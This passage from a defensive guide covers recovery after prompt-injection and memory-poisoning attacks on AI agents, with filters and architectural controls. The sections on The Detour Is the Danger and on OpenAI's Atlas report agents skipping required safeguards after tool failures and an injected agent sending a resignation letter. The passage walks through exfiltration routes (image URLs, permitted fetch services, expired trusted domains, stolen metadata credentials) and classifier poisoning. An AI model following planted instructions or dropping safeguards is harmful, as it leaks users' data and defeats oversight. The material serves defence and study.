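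In 150 staged cases, the program corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, which used a language model to judge what to repair, did so 77.3% of the time. The program also kept every harmless memory. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6% of cases with the program and 12.1% with the alternative, which redid more of the agent's work.

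One of the program's rules could let a failure return, because it takes a derived memory out of use only if that memory repeats a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number or a date. If an agent had concluded from a false bank account that a supplier's payment details need no checking, that conclusion would stay active.

Deleting entries by source is a blunter method. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agents' memory operations, compares seven procedures for cleaning a store planted with 30 malicious entries. Its score rewards removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison's return, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Deleting every entry from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of poison but failed when the malicious instruction was part of an otherwise genuine entry from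 a trusted source. No automatic procedure could remove that kind without also losing the genuine information, so the memorywire tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

A team can delete entries by source only if the store records where each one came from. Without that record, the team could use *MemAudit* (2026), which ranks entries by their estimated effect on the harmful behaviour and by how unusual they are. Removing the entries it flagged substantially reduced attack success in both test settings.

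### Selective deletion or full rollback

A full rollback replaces the entire memory or index with a copy from before the attack. It removes even the poisoned entries that nobody has found, so it is the safer choice when the logs have gaps or the attacker wrote many entries. The team must be confident that the copy predates the attack. If the logs are complete and the agent has learned a lot since the copy was made, selective deletion loses less legitimate data.

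Rollback can also undo changes the company made deliberately. If an employee told the assistant last week to stop sending documents to a former supplier, an older copy of its memory will not contain that instruction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, warns that recovery can restore revoked permissions and repeat payments. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback mechanism.

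An agent restored from a saved state can repeat a payment it has already made. A conventional program restarted this way usually sends the same request again, so the payment service can recognise the duplicate. In the experiments in *ACRFence* (2026), restored agents wrote different requests, which got past such checks. ACRFence therefore records irreversible actions and uses a second language model to compare the meaning of each new request with the recorded actions.

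*Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that most research on agent recovery focuses on restoring the agent's state, and examines whether facts that matter for security are still valid after a restore. Before the agent runs again, a team should compare the restored state with current permissions and with the payment and mail logs.

### Undoing actions

Clearing a conversation does not undo an email that the agent has sent. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions that change the outside world by whether, and how fully, someone can undo them:

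- A **reversible** action has an exact inverse. If the agent changed a customer's address and the old one is on record, someone can change it back.
- A **compensable** action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification.
- An **irreversible** action has no remedy, or only one that costs too much. Examples in *Task-State Governance* include deleting account archives and completing financial settlements.

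The same tool can take actions that can be cancelled, actions that can only be remedied afterwards, and actions that can't be undone. The online shop cancelled nine refunds that were still in the queue, but it can only ask for the money back on the five it had already paid. A leak is irreversible even if the recipient agrees to delete the email, because they may have read or copied it.

Responders should not rely on a tool's own description to decide which kind of action they are dealing with. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can come with a label such as "read-only" or "destructive", but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes the protocol's warning not to trust these labels unless they come from a trusted source.

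Responders should usually undo the latest action first, since it may depend on earlier ones. Database engineers have used this approach since the 1980s, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that adapt it. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these in reverse order if the work fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for an undo agent to revert. After an attack, responders should also check whether someone has already corrected a record, because restoring the old value could overwrite the correction.

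### Diagnosing which actions to undo

A long log may mix the attacker's actions with the user's. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, trained a small language model to separate them. By drift they mean that an agent has left its task, because of either an injection or its own mistake. A separate detector supplies the step where this seems to have begun, and the small model works backwards from there:

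1. It judges whether the step fits the user's task.
2. If the step does not fit, the model lists the changes the agent made.
3. It names the applications involved, so that the program can fetch their documentation.
4. It uses the documentation to sort the changes into reversible and irreversible ones.
5. After several consecutive steps that fit the task, it stops. It then either rolls the conversation back to before the drift or sends a report to a person.

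Whenever an agent has changed something, the program passes the case to a person rather than reversing the change itself. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal to future work, so their full tests cover only agents that had read things without altering anything. The tests used 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as mail and payments. The figures are task completion scores.

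| Agent | Source of the drift | No attack | Attack, no recovery | Recovery by the small model | Recovery by the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gone after rollback | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | Still present | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Still present | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

If the source of the attack was still present, such as a malicious email in the mailbox, the recovery model added a warning for the restarted agent. GPT-4o mini often failed to use this warning. Removing the email is more dependable than relying on the agent to ignore it.

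Sorting the changes is also the least certain part of the method. Another language model rated the answers at this step, and training improved the rating only from 0.72 to 0.78. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that the rating model may miss cases where the small model invents an undo function that the application lacks.

### Agents that drop safeguards while recovering

Some services may still be down during a restoration, and an agent may find a way around them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Detour Is the Danger*, using seven models and 12 kinds of task. Each task required a safeguard, such as backing up a file before changing it, scanning a file before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. They did 756 runs, some with everything working, some with random failures and some with failures aimed at the safeguard. The agents received no malicious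 instructions.

| Condition | Runs without the required protection | Runs that lost protection after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything working | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random failures | 37.2% | 9 of 247 (3.6%) |
| Failures aimed at the safeguard | 49.4% | 41 of 249 (16.5%) |

Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a failure, 39 still completed the task, so a team that checks only for task completion would miss the problem in those runs. Results varied widely by model. When failures targeted the safeguard, DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36. Most of the models tested belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

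In a second experiment with four of the models, agents went ahead without protection in 68 runs even though a verification tool had correctly shown that the safeguard was not in place.

Checks outside the model worked better. Ma and colleagues built a defence called Argus, which is separate from the kernel-level tool of the same name. Before each sensitive operation, it checks for evidence that the safeguard is in place, such as an identical backup of the file, and blocks the operation if it finds none. In 864 further runs, all 97 losses of protection occurred without the defence.

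Blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the safeguard failing, and 21 of 33 when the defence also gave guidance on other ways to meet the requirement.

For a response team, this means that scanners, approval services and backups should be working before the agents that depend on them return.

### Bringing service back in stages

Matsuoka and CoSAI both recommend restoring service gradually. For an agent with memory and tools, the stages could be:

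1. **New credentials.** The team issues these only after cleaning the plugins and startup settings, so that no leftover command can steal them.
2. **Read-only service.** The agent can search and answer, but it cannot write to memory or act. Employees know that it is under observation and where to report odd answers.
3. **Test accounts.** The team switches the tools on in a separate copy with invented customers and no real money. It repeats the original attack there, along with reworded versions, often enough to support a conclusion.
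4. **Permissions, one at a time.** The agent first gets the permissions whose effects are easiest to undo, such as saving drafts. Payments and outside mail come last. If something goes wrong, the most recently restored permission is the first thing to check.

CoSAI advises setting the criteria and required approvals for each stage in advance and monitoring more closely than usual. Each stage should last long enough for the relevant work to occur. For example, if an agent pays most invoices at the end of the month, two days without problems are weak evidence that it is working properly.

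### A false bank account in memory

In this invented example, a furniture maker has an agent that reads suppliers' mail, keeps notes in memory, updates supplier records and approves invoices of up to €5,000. On 3 March, the agent files a PDF that appears to come from a supplier called Norden, and stores the new bank account number it contains, ending in 4471, in memory. On 20 March, the real Norden asks why nobody has paid its invoice.

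The company suspends the agent's permissions and finds six sessions that used the false note.

| Date | What the agent did | Clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | Changed Norden's account in the supplier records | Restore the old number after phoning Norden |
| 9 March | Approved an invoice for €3,200, which the bank paid | Ask the bank to recover the money, and pay Norden |
| 12 March | Wrote a summary saying that Norden had changed banks and there was no need to confirm by phone | Delete it and write a new one from genuine messages |
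| 16 March | Emailed the false account number to a sister company | Phone the company and send a correction |
| 17 March | Answered a question about Norden and noted that it delivers on Tuesdays | Keep the note, because a genuine order confirmation supports it |
| 18 March | Scheduled a payment of €1,800 for 25 March | Cancel it |

The team first stops the payment due on 25 March. Correcting the supplier record would not stop it, because the scheduled payment has its own copy of the account number. The team then phones the sister company, which may be about to pay the same account.

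Restoring the memory from 2 March would remove both the false note and the summary. It would also delete 140 harmless notes, including an instruction from 10 March not to order from a supplier whose contract has ended. Because the logs are complete, the team can instead delete only the false note and the summary, after saving copies as evidence. A search for "4471" finds the false note but not the summary, which doesn't mention the number. The team finds the summary through the log, which shows which notes the agent read while writing it. The team also removes the PDF, rebuilds the document index and empties the cache.

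On 23 March, the purchasing agent returns with new credentials and read-only access. Employees using test accounts ask it in 20 different ways how to pay Norden and what to do when a supplier changes banks. All the answers about payment are correct, but one about changing banks says that a phone call is unnecessary. The team traces the error to the customer service agent, which shares notes with the purchasing agent every night and still has a copy of the summary. The team stops the sharing, deletes the copy from both agents and repeats the test without finding the error again.

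From 25 March the agent can save drafts, and from 30 March it can edit supplier records, with an employee phoning the supplier about any new bank account. The agent regains invoice approval on 7 April, after employees have handled the month-end payments themselves and found no other altered accounts. The bank has not recovered the €3,200.

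## What can new input and output filters do after an incident?

The furniture maker has cleaned up its purchasing agent, but another forged message could fool it, and the online shop's refund agent has the same problem. After an attack, a team can build a filter, a rule or classifier that blocks or alters an application's inputs or outputs. Input filters work best on attacks that resemble ones the team has already seen, and they also block some harmless requests. Output filters depend less on the attacker's wording.

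### From one message to a filter

The online shop has four copies of the message that made its agent request 14 refunds. Microsoft divides the work that follows into three stages. The team reduces the harm within the first hour, extends the protection to related attacks over the next 24 hours, and repairs the cause over the following days or weeks.

In the first hour, the analyst writes a temporary rule that sets aside any message containing the attacker's bank account number or a distinctive sentence from the text. This catches more than blocking the four sender addresses did, but the attacker can get past it with a new account and different wording. She gives the rule an owner and an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in place after it's needed.

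More people will now handle the message, perhaps including the shop's filter supplier, so an employee replaces the customer's name and order number with invented ones in the same format. She keeps the original with the evidence. She then sends the cleaned message to a test copy of the agent several times. If the attack no longer works, it probably depended on one of the details she replaced.

During the first day, the team uses this one sample to look for similar attacks. Microsoft recommends automating this work because people cannot review thousands of related items by hand. A language model writes several hundred variants of the sample. Some change the wording or language, some put the text in an attachment, and others ask for another customer's address instead of a refund. The team tries the variants on the test copy and widens the temporary rule to cover those that work. It also searches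 old mail for similar messages, which may reveal earlier attempts.

Over the next few days, the team trains a classifier on the variants and on ordinary mail. The ordinary mail has to include legitimate messages that resemble the attack, such as one from a customer who has changed banks and wants a refund to the new account. Otherwise, the classifier may treat any mention of a new account as an attack. If the shop rents its filter, the shop can send the samples to the supplier and may be able to adjust the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a message.

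The team also adds the original sample to a permanent test set, which it runs after every change to the model, prompt or filter. The test set includes some kinds of variant that the team kept out of the training data, such as all those in attachments, because the classifier could score well on near-copies of its training examples without recognising anything new.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with criteria for ending it. The shop might keep the agent's replies as drafts until 2,000 messages have passed with no missed attack and no more than two false alarms. At 400 messages a day, that takes five days.

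### Learning from a single example

This approach comes from research on jailbreaks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking each kind, instead of trying to build a defence that resists everything.

Peng and colleagues tested defences against six jailbreak strategies, such as writing a request in a cipher or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants per strategy, applying the same trick to other harmful requests. The researchers compared five ways of using these variants for defence and measured how often new attacks succeeded. Some attacks had the same form as the examples, while others had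 an altered form, such as Morse code where the example had used a simpler cipher.

Fine-tuning a classifier that checks the input worked best. With one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold for attacks of the same form and more than 15-fold for altered forms. Automatically written text-matching rules, which resemble the shop's temporary rule, also reduced the rate more than 15-fold for the same forms but were much less effective against altered ones. This supports Microsoft's advice to treat such rules as a stopgap.

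Most of the benefit came from training on more variants. When the classifier trained only on the observed examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across both kinds of test. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. Writing the variants with the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced attack success by only about 40%.

The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, its training data and this test both included harmless requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so it might do worse on another company's traffic.

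The method also depends on someone noticing successful attacks afterwards, and on each one doing limited harm. It therefore suits a shop that can lose €180 at a time better than a bank whose agent can move €1 million. Peng and colleagues tested the method on jailbreaks, not on injections hidden in emails or documents, so the shop should not expect the same results.

### Filters that keep learning

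*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) confirmed that a fixed filter can miss unfamiliar attacks. In its tests, LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used guard model, detected 50% of jailbreaks that split a harmful request into pieces for the target model to reassemble, 20% of those hidden in program code and 12% of those written in Base64, a common text encoding.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that is updated from published research. In a simulation, a model periodically searched for new papers on jailbreaks and added them to the guard's knowledge base. The guard did worse when the researchers appended common injection phrases to the jailbreaks. They think this was mainly because the extra text made the prompts harder to match with known attacks.

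Training a filter on attacks also gives attackers a way to influence it. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), production systems, including Anthropic's stricter ASL-3 safeguards, already use the rapid response method, in which a language model reads the attacker's text to write variants of it. The paper shows that attackers can use prompt injection at this step to put poisoned samples into the classifier's training data.

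An attacker who can poison a classifier's training data can make it block harmless text with a chosen feature, such as a keyword, or let through jailbreaks that contain a secret trigger. To let jailbreaks through, the attacker supplies malicious samples that all lack a certain concept, such as gardening, so the classifier learns to treat gardening as a sign of safety. Poisoning 1% of the training data made the classifier block up to 100% of the targeted harmless samples in the first kind of attack and miss up to 96% of jailbreaks in the second.

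The shop can reduce this risk by not giving tools to the model that writes variants and by having a person read a sample of its output. It should also keep the previous classifier. If the new one suddenly blocks every message about a particular product, the team can switch back while it checks the training data.

### OpenAI's cycle for its browser agent

A provider can also search for attacks itself and retrain the agent to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described this cycle for the Atlas browser's agent, which can read web pages, click and type on the user's behalf.

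1. OpenAI trains a language model as an attacker, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for attacks that succeed.
2. The attacker model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it.
3. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker model uses these to improve the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
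4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the injections that worked, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist.
5. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards outside the model.

In one example, the attacker model wrote an email telling the agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI says the attacker model also found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. The attacker model has an advantage over real attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning.

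By the time OpenAI described the cycle, all Atlas users had a version of the agent trained this way. OpenAI also feeds techniques from real attacks into the cycle. However, it does not give attack success rates from before and after the training, so its account does not show how much safer the agent became. It also does not say how long it takes to turn an attack into a repair. OpenAI considers it unlikely that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

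*DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to a separate filter. One program keeps developing new jailbreaks, and a guard model trains on them continuously. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks, more than any other guard in the comparison. That figure doesn't include the harmless requests a guard blocks by mistake, which can outnumber the attacks it catches.

### Ten attacks and a thousand false alarms

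Suppose an application receives a million requests a day, ten of which are attacks. Its filter blocks 99% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. On average, it blocks 9.9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests a day, so only about 1% of the requests it blocks are attacks.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Attacks blocked per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks as a share of blocked requests |
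|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.99 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |

Only a lower false alarm rate changes the last column much, because there are so few attacks that a better detection rate makes little difference. Reviewing all the blocked requests in the first row would take about 17 hours a day at one minute each. Even then, the filter would miss one attack every ten days, and more if attackers reword their messages until one passes.

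The same filter would work well at the online shop on the day of the attack, when four of the 400 messages it received were malicious. On average, the filter would block 3.96 attacks and 0.4 harmless messages, so 91% of what it blocked would be attacks. A strict rule can therefore make sense during an attack but become a nuisance a month later, when attacks are rare again.

The large application can increase the share of blocked requests that are attacks by filtering only where an attack could do serious harm. Suppose 20,000 of its million daily requests lead to a payment, including all ten attacks. If the filter checks only those requests, it wrongly blocks about 20 a day, and a third of the requests it blocks are attacks. The team can also hold a suspicious payment for approval instead of refusing the request, so that a false alarm only delays the customer briefly.

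Many false alarms come from shortcuts that the classifier learned. *JavelinGuard* (2025) cites earlier research that found most small classifiers for malicious prompts block too much harmless text because they react to certain keywords. Choosing the training data more carefully reduces the problem, so the shop needs to include genuine messages about new bank accounts in its examples.

### Blocking the way out

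Attackers commonly use images to get stolen data out of an application. The attacker injects an instruction for the model to include an image in its answer and write the stolen data into the image's web address. When the answer appears, the user's browser automatically requests the image, which sends the address and the data in it to the attacker's server.

An application can remove links and images from the model's answers before displaying them. It can also use a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which sites it may load images and other content from. In 2025, researchers demonstrated attacks that got past such defences in Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) and in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building business agents (ForcedLeak).

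| Defence | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Check for malicious input | The classifier missed instructions worded for a human reader | A public web form accepted long instructions in its description field |
| Separation of outside text from private data | Copilot combined an outsider's email with internal files | The agent combined the form's text with customer data |
| Removal of links and images from answers | The filter missed a less common link format | Salesforce did not yet enforce a list of trusted addresses |
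| Content security policy | A permitted Microsoft Teams service fetched any address it received | A permitted domain had expired, and anyone could buy it |

### EchoLeak: from January to May

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim Security's own account, explains how its researchers got past each defence in turn. The content security policy stopped the browser from loading an image from their server, so they looked for a permitted site that would make the request for them. They found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that fetched any address included in a request, and it passed on the stolen data. Their email also told the reader never to refer to it, so Copilot did not name it as a source.

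Ravia thinks injection classifiers are hard to train because good examples of real attacks are scarce, while attackers can choose almost any topic, tone or language. He thinks a better warning sign is an outside email that refers to private information beyond the email itself, such as the most sensitive item in the conversation. His company sells protection based on this idea, and his account includes no test results for it.

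According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the researchers reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, about four months later. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, said the process took five months, which he called very long for such a flaw. Microsoft had tried a repair in April but found related problems in May. Gruss said it also took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of flaw to them.

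Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence, but did not say what had changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips images and the less common link format from outside content. They say the changes also reportedly include options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Those options remove useful information along with the risk, but they do not depend on recognising an attack.

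### ForcedLeak: six weeks

In ForcedLeak, researchers at Noma Security entered instructions in the description field of a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from possible customers. Agentforce followed the instructions when an employee later asked it to deal with the enquiry. The agent put customer data into the address of an image on a domain that Salesforce still trusted but no longer owned. Anyone could have bought that domain for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

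Noma reported the Agentforce flaw on 28 July 2025, Salesforce acknowledged it on 31 July, and the main fix took effect on 8 September, 42 days after the report (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Since then, Agentforce has been blocked from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. Salesforce also took back the expired domain. Both changes were necessary because a list of trusted addresses offers no protection if an attacker can buy one of them.

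PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* describes a filter in Salesforce's web application that replaces every untrusted address with a marker before an answer appears, including addresses in images and page formatting. The browser then has no untrusted address to load, however the attacker worded the instruction.

TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that this filter, too, can block legitimate links, such as those to feedback forms or another company's documentation, until an administrator adds them to the list of trusted URLs. Each addition applies to the customer's whole Salesforce system, not only to its agents. PromptArmor advises against broad entries that cover sites where anyone can publish content.

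### The same gaps a year later

A repair can close one route and leave a similar one open. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has since repaired. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site, and the link passed the attacker's instructions to Copilot as a search. Copilot then put the title of one of the victim's emails into the address of an image, and that title could include a security code.

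Microsoft had a filter that turned images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed each answer as Copilot wrote it, so the browser requested images before the filter ran. Taler recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed.

The content security policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak. It permitted images from Bing, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted sites that Ravia published in 2025. If Microsoft had checked every site on that list for services that fetch other addresses, it might have found this route a year earlier. Teams should look for other ways the same defence could fail, as well as variants of the malicious text.

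A filter that removes links from answers on a web page does not check emails that an agent sends through a tool. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported in April that instructions in a public enquiry form could also make an Agentforce agent send customer data by email. A second flaw allowed a similar leak from a Microsoft Copilot agent. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) credits Capsule Security with discovering both flaws.

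### Checking what a tool is about to do

The program around the model can check the arguments of an email, payment or other tool call before carrying it out. A mail assistant's program could compare the recipient with a list of known customers. A browser agent's program could refuse to open a web address with a long string of data at the end. These checks apply to every tool call, whether or not the input filter flagged anything.

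In August 2025, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before its standard agents could take actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason. Confirmation helps where no simple rule can separate safe actions from unsafe ones, but it takes people's time.

At the online shop, the payment program could compare the bank account in each refund request with the account that paid for the order. This rule would have stopped all 14 fraudulent refunds, because they went to one account for orders from 14 customers. It would still work if the attacker wrote in another language or hid the text in an attachment. Customers who have changed banks would fail the check, so the program should send their requests to an employee instead of rejecting them.

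The rule would not stop someone who orders a €180 lamp and uses an injection to get a refund without returning it, because the account and the amount would both match the order. To catch that, the program would also have to check with the warehouse that the lamp had come back.

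## When should an incident change permissions or architecture?

The online shop's rule about bank accounts limits what the refund agent can do, whatever an attacker writes. An input filter only makes the agent less likely to follow an attacker's instructions. After an attack, a team has to decide which weaknesses it can handle with filters and which require different permissions or a different design.

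### If the attacker controlled the model again

One test is to assume that every filter has failed and that the attacker decides everything the model writes. The team lists what the model could still do with its tools, credentials and memory. If the company could accept the worst item on the list, a filter is enough. Otherwise, the team should change the system's permissions or architecture so that the model can no longer do it.

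The test doesn't depend on how good the filter is, because attackers can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The shop can accept that risk for a €180 refund, but a company could hardly accept it for its entire payroll file.

At the shop, a hijacked agent could still refund customers who had returned nothing. A daily limit of €2,000 in the payment service would cap that loss. The agent could also look up any order and put the customer's name and address in a reply to the attacker. A filter might detect a list of addresses but miss one that the model had translated or spelled out in words, so the shop needs to change the lookup tool.

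### Private data, outside text and a way out

An application is especially exposed if it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send data out. The mail assistant can do all three, so an attacker who took control of it could make it find last month's invoices and forward them. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent that theft but make the assistant less useful.

| What the company removes | What a hijacked assistant could still do | What employees lose |
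|---|---|---|
| Private data | Send out public information or nonsense | Answers about their own mail and files |
| Outside text | Little, because the attacker can no longer reach it by email | Help with messages from customers and suppliers |
| Ways to send data out | Mislead the employee or store false notes | Automatic replies, web pages and images in answers |

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an agent that knows the user's account number and summarises an email. The agent can leak the number in a web address only if it has access to both the inbox and a tool for fetching web pages. A review that examined each tool separately would have approved both, so the team has to test the whole application. It also has to look for less obvious ways for data to leave, such as the images that EchoLeak used.

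A team that checks only for the combination of all three would miss attacks that need fewer. The refund fraud used no private data, and at Cline an issue title and a shell were enough to run the attacker's code.

### Narrower tools, or none

The shop's lookup tool accepts any order number. In a narrower version, the program takes the customer's email address from the mail server, checks that it isn't forged and returns only that customer's orders. The model cannot choose a different customer, so an attacker who controls the model sees only their own orders. Customers who write from a new address have to log in or wait for an employee.

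An administrator can narrow credentials in the same way. If employees use the mail assistant only to find information, its token needs permission to read mail but not to send it. Removing the send permission takes a few minutes.

A company can remove a feature that is worth little, as Cline did with its issue-sorting agent. The shop might remove its agent's memory, which saves customers from repeating a few details but could carry an attacker's instructions into later conversations.

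### AgentCorruption

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Zenity published under that name on 8 October 2026. The attack showed how much can depend on one credential. Zenity's researchers studied Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that runs customers' agents, each in its own small virtual machine that should keep it apart from the others.

The researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests. In a chat, they asked it to fetch data from a local address inside its virtual machine and send the result to their server, and it did. That address belongs to a metadata service, which supplies temporary credentials for the agent's execution role, the set of permissions it has in the customer's AWS account. The researchers could then use the credentials from their own computer without the agent.

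The default role covered AgentCore resources throughout the same account and region, so the researchers could reach the other agents there.

| What the default role permitted | What the researchers did with it |
|---|---|
| Listing log groups | Found the region's other agents and memory stores |
| Downloading software images | Obtained other agents' source code |
| Calling agents | Reached internal agents that were never meant to be public |
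| Reading stored sessions | Read other users' private conversations |
| Writing and deleting session events | Changed conversations and long-term memory |
| Reading stored secrets | Retrieved keys for connected services |

They also planted instructions in other agents' memories to fetch a page from the attacker before every answer and do what was written there. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the planted instructions would have remained.

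Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad default role on 12 January. On 14 February, AWS switched newly deployed agents to a stricter version of the metadata service, which requires callers to request a session token first. According to Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026), this makes the attack much harder to carry out with a simple web request. An agent with a shell could still make both requests, so the role's permissions matter more.

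Those permissions had not changed when Zenity checked on 22 June. By 29 September, AWS had removed the default role's ability to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets, though Zenity doesn't know exactly when. Spcnet.it knew of no real attacks that used this method.

AWS disputes that this was a vulnerability. Cornelißen reports that a spokesperson called the research "expected and documented behavior". Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, adds that AWS warns in its documentation that any code inside the virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials. AWS advises customers to grant as few permissions as possible, and never more than the person using the agent has.

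That advice is sound, but the default role did not follow it. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, separately warned that the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit created let agents access each other's memory. Customers should check their existing roles, because a new default may not change them. Reading hundreds of roles by hand is slow, and Amazon has begun to automate such checks. In December, EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* reported on Greenlight, an AWS system that uses automated reasoning to check agents' access controls.

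### Separating the plan from the outside text

When an agent needs a powerful tool for its ordinary work, narrowing its permissions does not help, but the team can limit how outside text influences its use of that tool. CaMeL (2025) does this by dividing the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the design.

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to send Anna the delivery date from a supplier's latest message.

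1. A privileged model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program: find the message, extract the date, look up Anna's address, send her the date.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out these steps.
3. To extract the date, the interpreter gives the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools. An instruction in the message to forward invoices has no effect on the plan, because the privileged model never sees it.
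4. The interpreter attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against the deployer's policy.

The attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false date. The tags matter more when the plan uses a value from the message, for example if the employee asks the assistant to reply to an address given in the message. The tags show that an outsider supplied the address, so the interpreter can block private files from being sent to it.

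*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests, has been the main test of this design. CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's injection attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. Debenedetti and colleagues, who developed CaMeL, reported that it completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, so the design reduced the number of completed tasks by about one twelfth.

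CaMeL did worse in the Argus tests, where agents ran commands on a Linux computer and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. A company with a coding agent should expect results closer to Argus than to AgentDojo.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) evaluates a successor to CaMeL for groups of agents that message each other, comparing it with agents that each run CaMeL separately and agents that rely only on their models' own resistance. Both CaMeL versions needed extra documentation to be reasonably useful, because CaMeL's privileged model has to write the program before it sees any tool output. An ordinary agent can work out the structure of a tool's output by looking at it, but with CaMeL someone has to describe in advance what each tool returns. The paper calls this a modest, one-time job, which is fair if the tools are stable but less so if they change every week.

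Tags can also miss a leak. In one of Dongol's examples, a program asks the quarantined model a question about an email and sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Neither number is private, so the tag check allows both. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, each message reveals something about the notes. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to prevent this by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol has not yet analysed that mode.

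FIDES, a related system, labels messages and tool results, and allows a tool call only if the decision to make it is based on trusted input. This blocks injected actions more directly, but it also blocks useful actions that depend on the contents of an email.

### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

In November 2026, Dongol proved a theorem about a simpler rule, under which a monitor outside the model waits until an agent first reads untrusted text, then permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. The theorem applies to agents that follow a plan fixed before they read any outside text.

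The proof needs a definition of a leak that excludes disclosures the user intended. For example, a user may want an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys outside text.

An agent lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's private data, such as two account numbers, if the attacker sends the same text in both cases and gets different messages back. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever it lets an attacker tell two values apart, the reference agent would also do so in response to some text the attacker could have sent.

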